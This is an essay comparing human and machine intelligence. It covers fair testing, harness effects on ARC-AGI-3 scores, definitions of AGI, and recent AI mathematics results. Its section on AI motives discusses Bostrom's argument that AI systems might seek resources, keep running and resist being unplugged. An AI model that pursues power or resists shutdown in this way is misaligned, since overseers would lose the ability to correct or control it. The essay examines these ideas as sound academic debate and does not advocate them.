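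A test always compares whole systems. Bryson requires an intelligent system to perceive, act and link the two, and a failure in any of these can cause a low score. So can too little time, a poor memory or missing instructions. This uncertainty about the cause is a bigger problem when we compare people with machines, because the two often get the same task in quite different forms.

Beck's change was fair because it made the strings easier to grab without making it easier to work out which one to pull. If he had put the right string in the gibbon's hand, its success would not have shown that it could choose the right one. So whenever someone adjusts a test, we should ask whether the change helps the test-taker show an ability or does part of the task for it.

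### What someone can do and what they show

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone wrote that he thought researchers who compared people with machines had neglected the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what someone knows or can work out, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker of English still muddles sentences when tired. Firestone asked for "species-fair" comparisons.

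Firestone was mainly interested in image recognition. Researchers can take a photograph of a panda, add a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice, and get a neural network to label it a gibbon. The network then seems not to know what a panda is, but the comparison is unfair because people can't see the noise that fooled it. Firestone suggested giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

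Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues had tried something like this in 2018. They put a rough model of the human retina in front of their networks, altered images to fool those networks, and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People also made more mistakes with the altered images. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone used images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks confidently label as objects. A person would naturally call such an image "static", but the network didn't have that label. When people had to choose from the network's labels, they picked the same one as the network more often than chance. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed this work in 2020 and found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot with the choice of images and labels. Fairer tests therefore reduced the difference between people and networks,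 but a large difference remained.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found a similar problem in tests of grammar. In "The dogs that the man near the houses feeds bark", one clause sits inside another, and a reader has to connect "bark" to "dogs" across two other nouns. Earlier experiments by Yair Lakretz and colleagues suggested that people handle the hardest sentences of this kind better than language models do. But the people had received instructions and training, while the models got the sentences with no explanation. In a paper first released in 2022, Lampinen gave large models a short prompt that contained much less than the human training. The models then did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human experiment included.

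The prompt may have given the models some of the ability they showed, just as training may have given people some of theirs. Lampinen reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. His study therefore removes the evidence that people were better, though it doesn't settle whether the models had the full ability before the prompt.

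Both studies tested models that are now long out of date, but newer work suggests that the problem affects some models more than others. In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models on the same abilities using more and less demanding methods. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical is more demanding than checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. The more demanding methods produced lower scores, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between two machines, as well as between a machine and a person.

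Recent comparisons still contain mismatches, though researchers now tend to report them. In *Game2Player* (2026), 15 people played video games in real time, while the models could pause the game at every step. The people succeeded at about 52% of the tasks, which the paper treats as a reference for first-time play rather than an upper limit on human performance. *DiG-bench* (2026) gave people and AI agents the same information about its games, but told people to take their time and encouraged them to use pen and paper. Many of its players came from puzzle-solving communities. This matters less than usual because the researchers used the human games only to confirm that people could win.

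### A checklist

Anyone who compares people with machines should try to match the following conditions, and report the ones they can't match:

| Condition | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Perception | Do both get the same information, in a form they can use? |
| Actions | Can both make every move the task needs, and may either run code? |
| Time | Does the task wait while they think? |
| Memory | What can each keep from earlier turns, including notes? |
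| Instructions | Did both get the same explanation, examples and practice? |
| Experience | Has either seen these tasks, or close copies, before? |
| Human reference | Who took part, and whose score counts as "human"? |
| Resources | How much money, energy and computing did each score take? |

Matching a condition isn't always straightforward, because there can be more than one way to do it. Suppose a person and a machine get these scores on a puzzle that we can present as a picture or as a grid of numbers:

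| | Picture | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 10 |
| Machine | 70 | 40 |

If the person sees the picture and the machine gets the numbers, the person leads by 40 points. If both get the picture, the lead shrinks to 10, and if both get the numbers, the machine leads by 30. To compare them at their best, we should give each the format that suits it, which here is the picture for both. We can know this only by testing both the person and the machine on both formats.

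### ARC-AGI-3

The best current example is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, co-founded the foundation. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the private ones are harder.

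An AI's score depends on how many actions it uses. If the human reference for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, then it scores

$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$

for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the reference scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the reference on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes about each move without lowering its score.

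The foundation recruited testers from the general public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 486 people took part in 90-minute sessions, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that any one person could solve them all.

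The human reference for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up don't affect it, so an average tester would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The human reference has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that it was the second-best of the ten players, but it is now the median player. If five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the second-best player took 25 and the median player took 30. An AI that takes 50 actions therefore scores 25% under the old rule and 36% under the new one.

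People also saw the boards as coloured pictures, while models got them as text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format wasn't what held models back. It cites results from a custom harness (the software around a model) built at Duke University. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, although the board was still given as text. On another game, it scored 0% both times. The 97.1% score shows that the text format didn't make success impossible, but the format could still have been a serious handicap that the harness helped the model overcome.

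In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that perception is the main difficulty. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With the board as a grid of numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with an image and a description of what was on the board, it needed 12. When it could also write and run code, it finished in 6, fewer than the human reference of about 10. However, he ran only one trial per format, on one introductory level. The last improvement also came from a new tool, so it isn't evidence about perception.

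Earlier experience is harder to match. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers, the model named the right colours in its reasoning without being told which colour each number stood for. It had probably seen many such puzzles in training. The human testers had a lifetime of experience with other things, such as objects, walls and video games. Keeping most of the games private prevents models from memorising them, but it can't make the earlier experience of humans and models the same.

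### Which system scored 99.9%?

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, but the model scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official results. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only 42 full boards.

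OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the history gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and it ran the test itself. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports an even larger effect of the same kind for OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize tested it with a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction:

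| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Effort makes a big difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other. This fits OpenAI's observation that the earlier model spent much of its thinking working out the game again at every turn. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, the model may have done its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness kept.

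Both columns show scores for the same network, but this report treats the network with each harness as a separate agent. If we write an agent's mapping as $f(h) = g(c(h))$, where $c(h)$ is what the agent retains of its history $h$, then the harness helps determine $c$. With a different memory, the same network responds to different contexts, so the agent has a different mapping. The network has no score by itself because it needs a harness to play.

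The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* somewhat overstates the harness's role. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% probably came from the model. But the article is right to criticize the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which also appeared in The Next Web's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

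Which harness is fairer depends on what we want to compare. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it on those grounds. The Provider Adapter is probably better for comparing a model with people, at least for memory, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter also passes the test that Beck's raised strings pass, since it returns the model's own reasoning without adding advice on how to win. A harness with strategies written by people who know the games is more like putting the string in the gibbon's hand. ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately.

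Even with the adapter, the conditions weren't equal. People had no scratch pad and at most half an hour per game, while Astra could keep notes and think for as long as its settings allowed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a bonus for each game completed, although this was mostly payment for their time.

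By the benchmark's measure, though, Astra did better than people. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

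Later results also show how much resources matter. Banwait reports an official score of 16.53 in ARC Prize's competition, in which an open model must play hidden games on a single graphics processor, within nine hours and without an internet connection. An early prize-winner had scored 1.21 under these conditions. His paper also lists several scores near 100 from other teams, but those are self-reported results on the public games. The difference between 16.53 and Astra's 99.9 does not measure how much the two models differ in intelligence.

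### How fast people and computers communicate

ARC-AGI-3 removes time pressure by waiting for the player. This could matter because people turn information into action slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take about 5.5 seconds to memorise its arrangement. Identifying one of the roughly $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so they take in about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses receive around a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what people choose to do.

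Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A typist also keeps her balance, breathes, and corrects the path of each finger, mostly without noticing. This is a good objection if the estimate is meant to measure everything the brain does, but a weaker one if it is meant to measure deliberate choices, as most tests do.

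The figure also depends on how predictable we assume behaviour is. Shieber's assumptions about conversation gave about 17 bits per second. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues found an average of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, but they predicted each syllable only from the one before it. Someone who follows the meaning of a sentence can predict more of it, and so learns less from each syllable.

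In ARC-AGI-3, a choice among six buttons and 4,096 cells carries at most 12 bits, so a person who makes a move every second is near the limit that Zheng and Meister propose. A model can take a minute over each move without lowering its score, because the game waits for each move. If the game ran in real time, the slow model would do much worse, and its score would partly measure speed.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence compares how fast a system communicates with how fast it computes. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, calls the ratio between them the *embodiment factor*:

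$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$

He gives a desktop computer about $10^{10}$ operations per second and a connection of $10^9$ bits per second, for a ratio of 10. For a person, he uses an estimate that simulating a brain would take about $10^{18}$ operations per second and rounds human communication to 100 bits per second, for a ratio of $10^{16}$. A person can therefore pass on almost none of what they work out, a far smaller share than a computer can.

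The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, since simulating something can take far more computation than the thing itself does. But even if the estimate is a million times too high, a person's ratio is still a billion times the desktop's. The estimate for computers is more out of date. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that many companies have used for AI, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second and often sends its results over a link that carries $4 \times 10^{11}$ bits per second. Its ratio is about 2,500, much higher than the desktop's but far below a person's.

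Lawrence thinks that people cope with their narrow communication channel by building detailed models of one another. He retells a wordless scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home and finds his partner, whose mother is seriously ill, sitting on the sofa. He goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows.

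It is hard to give people and machines equivalent instructions. "Your goal is to win" is a complete explanation for someone who has played a hundred games and knows what experimenters usually want, but a machine may learn much less from it. A person's answers also reveal only a tiny part of what she knows, while a machine can write pages in the time she takes to write a sentence. A test that rewards long answers under a time limit will therefore favour the machine even if the person knows more.

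For Lawrence, a fair comparison is between two agents with the same goal and the same information about their environment, and the more intelligent one achieves the goal with fewer resources, such as energy. By this standard, a machine that matches a person's score is still less intelligent if it uses more resources. ARC Prize estimates that a human tester's brain used energy equivalent to less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

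### One score or ten

A single score doesn't show which of these differences produced it, so one alternative is to test abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests correlate: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of an overall score.

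*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports overall scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. The scores for separate abilities are more informative because they show which ones improved. Vision rose from 0% to 40% and hearing from 0% to 60%, which together account for 10 of the 31 points gained overall. Both models scored 30% for speed, 40% for memory retrieval and 0% for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

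The same paper objects to averaging the ten scores, because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system that scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage would average 90%, although it might be useless for a job where it had to remember on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. Multiplying the scores seems too harsh, since a single zero would make the total zero and a blind judge would get no credit for reasoning. As with chess and cooking, an overall score needs weights, and the right weights depend on what we want the system for.

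Profiles may also be harder to interpret for machines than for people. Psychologists can use a person's results on a few visual puzzles to predict that person's results on others, because people who are good at some tend to be good at the rest. Nobody has shown that machines' abilities are correlated in the same way, so a machine that scores 40% for vision might be excellent at reading charts and very bad at judging distances. The ten categories may therefore need to be different for machines.

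Hendrycks and colleagues chose separate tests partly because a system may get through a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. For example, compaction lets a model continue a long game by reading its own summary of earlier play, which partly substitutes for long-term memory. The summary is as good as a memory if we care about how well the system plays, but knowing that the model depends on summaries helps us predict what will go wrong when the task lasts for months.

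### When equal conditions hide a real advantage

One objection to matching test conditions is that a machine that sees better than a person, works faster and never loses track of its earlier reasoning may be more capable, so a test that removes these advantages makes it look worse than it is. OpenAI makes a practical version of this argument when it recommends testing models with the settings its products use, because those settings match how people will use them. This advice suits a customer who wants to know how well a product works.

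Bryson's definition also gives the objection some support, because it requires a system to perceive and to act, and the phrase "the right time" makes speed matter. The original test with gibbons also measured a real limitation, since a gibbon that finds the string on a flat floor still won't get the food. The researchers' mistake was to conclude that gibbons couldn't work out what the string was for.

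Whether we should equalise conditions depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a warehouse owner has to choose between a guard and a camera system for spotting burglars at night. If the system can see in the dark and the guard can't, that is a real advantage, and the owner should test them in the dark. But suppose the system wins that test, and the guard then does better when both watch the same well-lit recordings. In that case, the guard is better at judging what is suspicious, and the system won because of its sensor. The owner might then get the best results by giving the guard a night-vision camera, which neither test would have suggested by itself.

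We can't separate some advantages in this way. We can give a guard a better camera, but we can't give her a machine's speed, and slowing down the machine may change which methods work best for it. Memory is also hard to separate because it is partly in the network and partly in the harness. In these cases, a tester can help most by reporting several scores with the conditions for each, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

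## Whether intelligence can be fully general or far beyond human

Most comparisons between people and machines use tasks that people chose, usually because people can do them. But many researchers aim for a system that does well at more or less everything, which they call *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. In the chapter that contains her full definition of intelligence, Bryson calls AGI "obviously a myth", then corrects herself to say it is two myths.

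She says people use the term both for an AI that can learn anything without limits and for an AI that resembles a human being. She thinks it makes no sense to combine these, since human intelligence has severe limits. In response to the hope for unlimited AI, she argues that no amount of intelligence, natural or artificial, can solve every problem. She also thinks that even an extremely powerful AI is very unlikely to be much like a person, because its motives will be different.

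### Too many plans to check

Bryson argues against unlimited intelligence by counting possible plans. An agent that can take 100 actions has $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ possible two-step plans and $100^n$ possible $n$-step plans, so it has $10^{20}$ ten-step plans. As with the possible orders for 20 errands, a faster computer hardly helps, because one that is a million times faster can check plans only three steps longer in the same time. People have far more than 100 actions available and take far more than ten steps in a day.

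Her conclusion is true, and we don't need the counting to establish it. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

The number of plans can be a very poor guide to the difficulty of a particular problem, though. If the ten steps are five separate errands with two steps each, a planner can deal with the errands one at a time and check only $5 \times 10{,}000 = 50{,}000$ possibilities. If she can see at a glance which three of the 100 actions are worth considering at each step, only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ plans remain. Bryson accepts that some ways of searching are more effective than others, at least for specific purposes.

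There may also be shortcuts that nobody has found yet. Computer scientists have long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles about setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. With 100 switches there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ settings. Under the hypothesis, the work any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, and released the output for experts to study. If the disproof is correct, such puzzles could still be very hard, but less hard than the number of settings suggests.

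The arithmetic doesn't limit intelligence to the human level either. If two planners each have time to check 100,000 plans, one who can narrow the choice to ten actions at every step can look five steps ahead, and one who can narrow it to three can look ten steps ahead. The number of possible plans multiplies with each added step for both, but the second is a far better planner. Bryson's argument doesn't rule out machines that are better than people in this way. She doesn't claim that it does, and she lists lip-reading, transcribing speech and playing go among the things that machines already did better than people when she wrote.

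So the argument refutes only the belief in unlimited intelligence, which few people who talk about AGI hold. Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard for AGI at the level of a well-educated adult, who can't solve every problem. Bryson's best answer is that people often start from a modest definition like this one and then expect the machine to have no limits. That is a fair criticism of some predictions, but it doesn't show that AGI in the modest sense is a myth.

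### Are people general?

Bryson's point about human limits came up again in December 2025, in a public argument between two of the best-known people in AI. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because people can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

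Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that in practice, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

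The appeal to Turing machines is weak evidence that human intelligence is fully general. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, but a cheap microchip with enough memory can also run any program, and nobody calls the chip intelligent for that reason. Running a program also doesn't require the ability to find the right one. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is much better evidence. Natural selection can't have prepared our ancestors specifically for chess or for building jet aircraft, so people must have abilities that reach well beyond the tasks that shaped them.

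A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if human brains are Turing machines in theory, limited time, memory and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We can illustrate the memory limit with a rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no signals. Writing down a typical rule of this kind takes about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ bits. A human brain has perhaps $10^{15}$ connections between its cells, so each connection would have to store about $10^{15}$ bits to hold one such rule.

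No computer could store the rule either, and nobody would want it, because most such rules are long lists of random answers. The number shows that people aren't universal learners, but Hassabis had already conceded that no finite system is. It doesn't measure how well people do on problems that somebody might want to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. In place of AGI they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which means AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This demands more breadth than most definitions of AGI do, so much of their objection is to the word "general". They also don't specify which tasks count as useful, so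 their measure, like all the others, requires choosing how much weight to give each task.

Goldfeder and colleagues' more testable claim is that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. They say the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. They also argue that a system with finite energy has less energy for each task as the number of tasks grows. That would be right if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns to read also gets better at following recipes and understanding contracts. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on related tasks can help, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other.

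GPT-6 Astra is an awkward case for Goldfeder and colleagues. The released model outperformed people on ARC-AGI-3, and an earlier version solved research problems in several branches of mathematics. They could answer that the model has specialised internally, since they allow that a generalist might match the specialists by sending each question to a different part of itself. They may be right, but by Bryson's definition, a system that contains many specialists and picks the right one each time has a single mapping that works in a very wide range of contexts, and most people would call that general.

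LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about what machines can do than about the meaning of "general". Columbia Engineering reports that LeCun believes machines can reach human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men doubted the language models of the time would lead to it, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### Would a powerful AI want what people want?

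Bryson argues against humanlike AI on the grounds that people's social ambitions come from their ape ancestry, not their intelligence. Every species explores only a small part of what it could do, and which part depends on how it survives. An artefact has no such ancestry, so she expects it to have quite different motives.

Language models make this less clear than it was in 2018, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. In 2017 Bryson, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan found that simple statistics about which words occur together reproduce many human prejudices. If a machine can absorb stereotypes from text, it might also absorb rivalry, vanity or a reluctance to be switched off.

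Bryson's best answer is that having a pattern of words is different from having a motive. In the chapter for lawyers, she says that anyone can write a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!", but nobody can program the aversion people have to losing their social standing and years of a short life. She imagines a robot fitted with a camera, a timer and a bomb that goes off if the robot sees nobody for ten minutes. A person in that position would be terrified, while the robot might carry on as before.

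This is a good argument that punishment won't deter machines, but it is less reassuring about how they will behave. A system that has learned from human writing to act like a jealous rival may do the same harm without feeling jealous, and Bryson herself defines intelligence in terms of actions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Bryson that an AI's goals could be nothing like ours, which is why he worries. In a 2012 paper that she cites, he argued that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. He also argued that means such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and getting resources are useful for a very wide range of goals. A machine that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both will get more done with ten computers than with one, and both will stop if someone unplugs them.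 On this view, an AI could try to gain power without any apelike wish to dominate.

Bryson replies that such stories ignore how engineers build things. She gives the example of a chess-playing robot that learns to shoot the people who turn it off at night. She calls the idea ludicrous because nobody has ever made a chess program that can fire a gun, or one that represents any resource off the board, except possibly time. In the terms used here, a resource that a system can't detect or act on has no place in its mapping.

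This answer is complete for chess programs, but it gets weaker as designers give systems more to perceive and do. An AI agent that can read web pages, run code and spend money can detect and act on several of the things on Bostrom's list. Bryson would say that somebody chose to give it those powers and should be responsible for the results, but knowing who is responsible doesn't tell us how the agent will behave.

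Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because a resource can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. If a program has until Friday to prove one theorem and can finish by Thursday on the computer it has, taking over a data centre would only slow it down. The argument works best for an agent with many options, a long time to use them, and a goal it can always pursue further.

Bryson's discussion of corporations gives Bostrom some support. She accepts that corporations try to dominate, and attributes this partly to the people inside them and partly to the "undisciplined, evolutionary means" through which they gain size and power. If such selection helps produce this behaviour in corporations, we should ask whether repeated training, followed by market competition, could do the same in AI agents. Bryson concludes that intelligent systems of this sort need regulation, and Bostrom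 would probably agree.

### Was there already an intelligence explosion?

The Decoder reports that in May 2026 LeCun suggested language models aren't intelligent, because someone shows real intelligence by solving new problems without any prior training. According to Bryson, nothing intelligent works quite that way, because every agent relies heavily on the stored results of earlier computation, and greater intelligence comes from reusing more of them.

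Genes and culture both store solutions. Bryson describes evolution as a huge parallel search that collects its results very inefficiently, since a good solution spreads only as fast as its carriers reproduce. Culture is much faster because one person can tell another about a useful trick the same day. It also filters what it stores, because people tend to pass on the inventions that bring the most benefit for the effort of teaching them. Machine learning draws on both stores when it finds patterns in data that people have collected.

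Bryson says that many minds can share a search only if they can divide up the problem, recognise a solution when one of them finds it, and communicate it to the others. She thinks language is why people are so much better at this than other animals, and why human technology is so far ahead of theirs.

She uses this account to reinterpret a famous prediction. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

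Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and $R$, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, $O$ doesn't depend much on $I$. Once the system does most of the work, $O$ grows along with $I$. If $R$ stays the same, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If $R$ falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if each improvement makes the next one harder, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate, without any explosion. Good's argument gives a reason why $O$ might grow, but it doesn't cover how $R$ would change.

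Bryson doesn't find the idea of an explosion absurd. She agrees that systems that learn how to learn can grow exponentially, and says the mistake is to place this in the future, because it already describes human culture since the invention of writing. The slides for a 2026 talk by Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, put it in one line: "The 'intelligence explosion' is us", meaning people enhanced by AI. She counts every machine, and especially writing, as a kind of AI. (Her dates are loose. She gives 10,000 years in the chapter and 12,000 in the slides, which fits the beginnings of farming, while the earliest known writing is a little over 5,000 years old.)

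Bryson argues that a growing intelligence with badly chosen priorities already exists, so the danger is real but not special to AI. People have turned much of the world's living matter and fossil fuel into more living matter of fewer species, and nobody planned this. One of her slides reads "We're the Paperclips", a reference to Bostrom's well-known example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible.

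Human history shows that a system can get better at improving itself, but it is a weaker guide to how fast Good's process would go. Over the past 10,000 years the human brain has barely changed, and each generation has had to spend about twenty years learning what the previous one knew. In Good's process the designer itself improves at each round, and a finished program can be copied in minutes. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks history shows that growth could speed up greatly again, because it has done so before. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones.

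Bryson could reply that machines that design machines would still need chips, electricity and experiments, all of which take time. She could add that the number of possible designs grows in the same way as the number of plans. These are good reasons to expect $R$ to rise, but we can't tell from them whether it will rise faster than $O$.

Another of her arguments is weaker. She says that even if AI competed with us through natural selection, we would have no real reason to expect extinction, because people haven't wiped out the many species, mostly microbes, that they depend on. But people have wiped out many species they didn't depend on, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI continues to depend on us.

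### Have the gains from mining human knowledge run out?

In the chapter, which Bryson says she submitted in September 2018, she attributed much of AI's recent growth to better ways of "mining" what people and nature had already discovered. Because this strategy reuses existing knowledge, she expected it to "soon plateau", when artificial and human intelligence came to share the same boundary of knowledge. Similarly, a student who learns only from a library will improve quickly for a while, but she can't learn more than the library contains. Bryson repeated the forecast in July 2019, adding that the boundary itself was probably moving outwards faster than before because of the extra computing power and people's better access to one another's minds.

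The prediction of "soon" has held up poorly. In 2019, language models had been trained on very little of what people have written. For several years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers made large gains by training bigger models on more of it.

It is harder to test whether a plateau comes at the boundary of human knowledge. General scores don't help much. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, but most benchmarks consist of problems whose answers somebody already knows, so a model's score could keep rising even if the model were only catching up with existing knowledge. Unsolved problems make a better test, and mathematics has plenty of them.

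OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published results on ten more problems from an internal version of Astra. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had been open for at least ten years. Each proof also came with a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each problem, though Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also claimed mathematical advances.

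The later results are bigger, but their status is less clear. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a Lean version. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven with a million-dollar prize. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a formal argument follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that it matches the paper's argument and answers the question they asked.

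In October OpenAI put more than 700 further manuscripts online. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, which leaves roughly 400 without one. Within two days, three papers were withdrawn because of a significant error, and others needed correcting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

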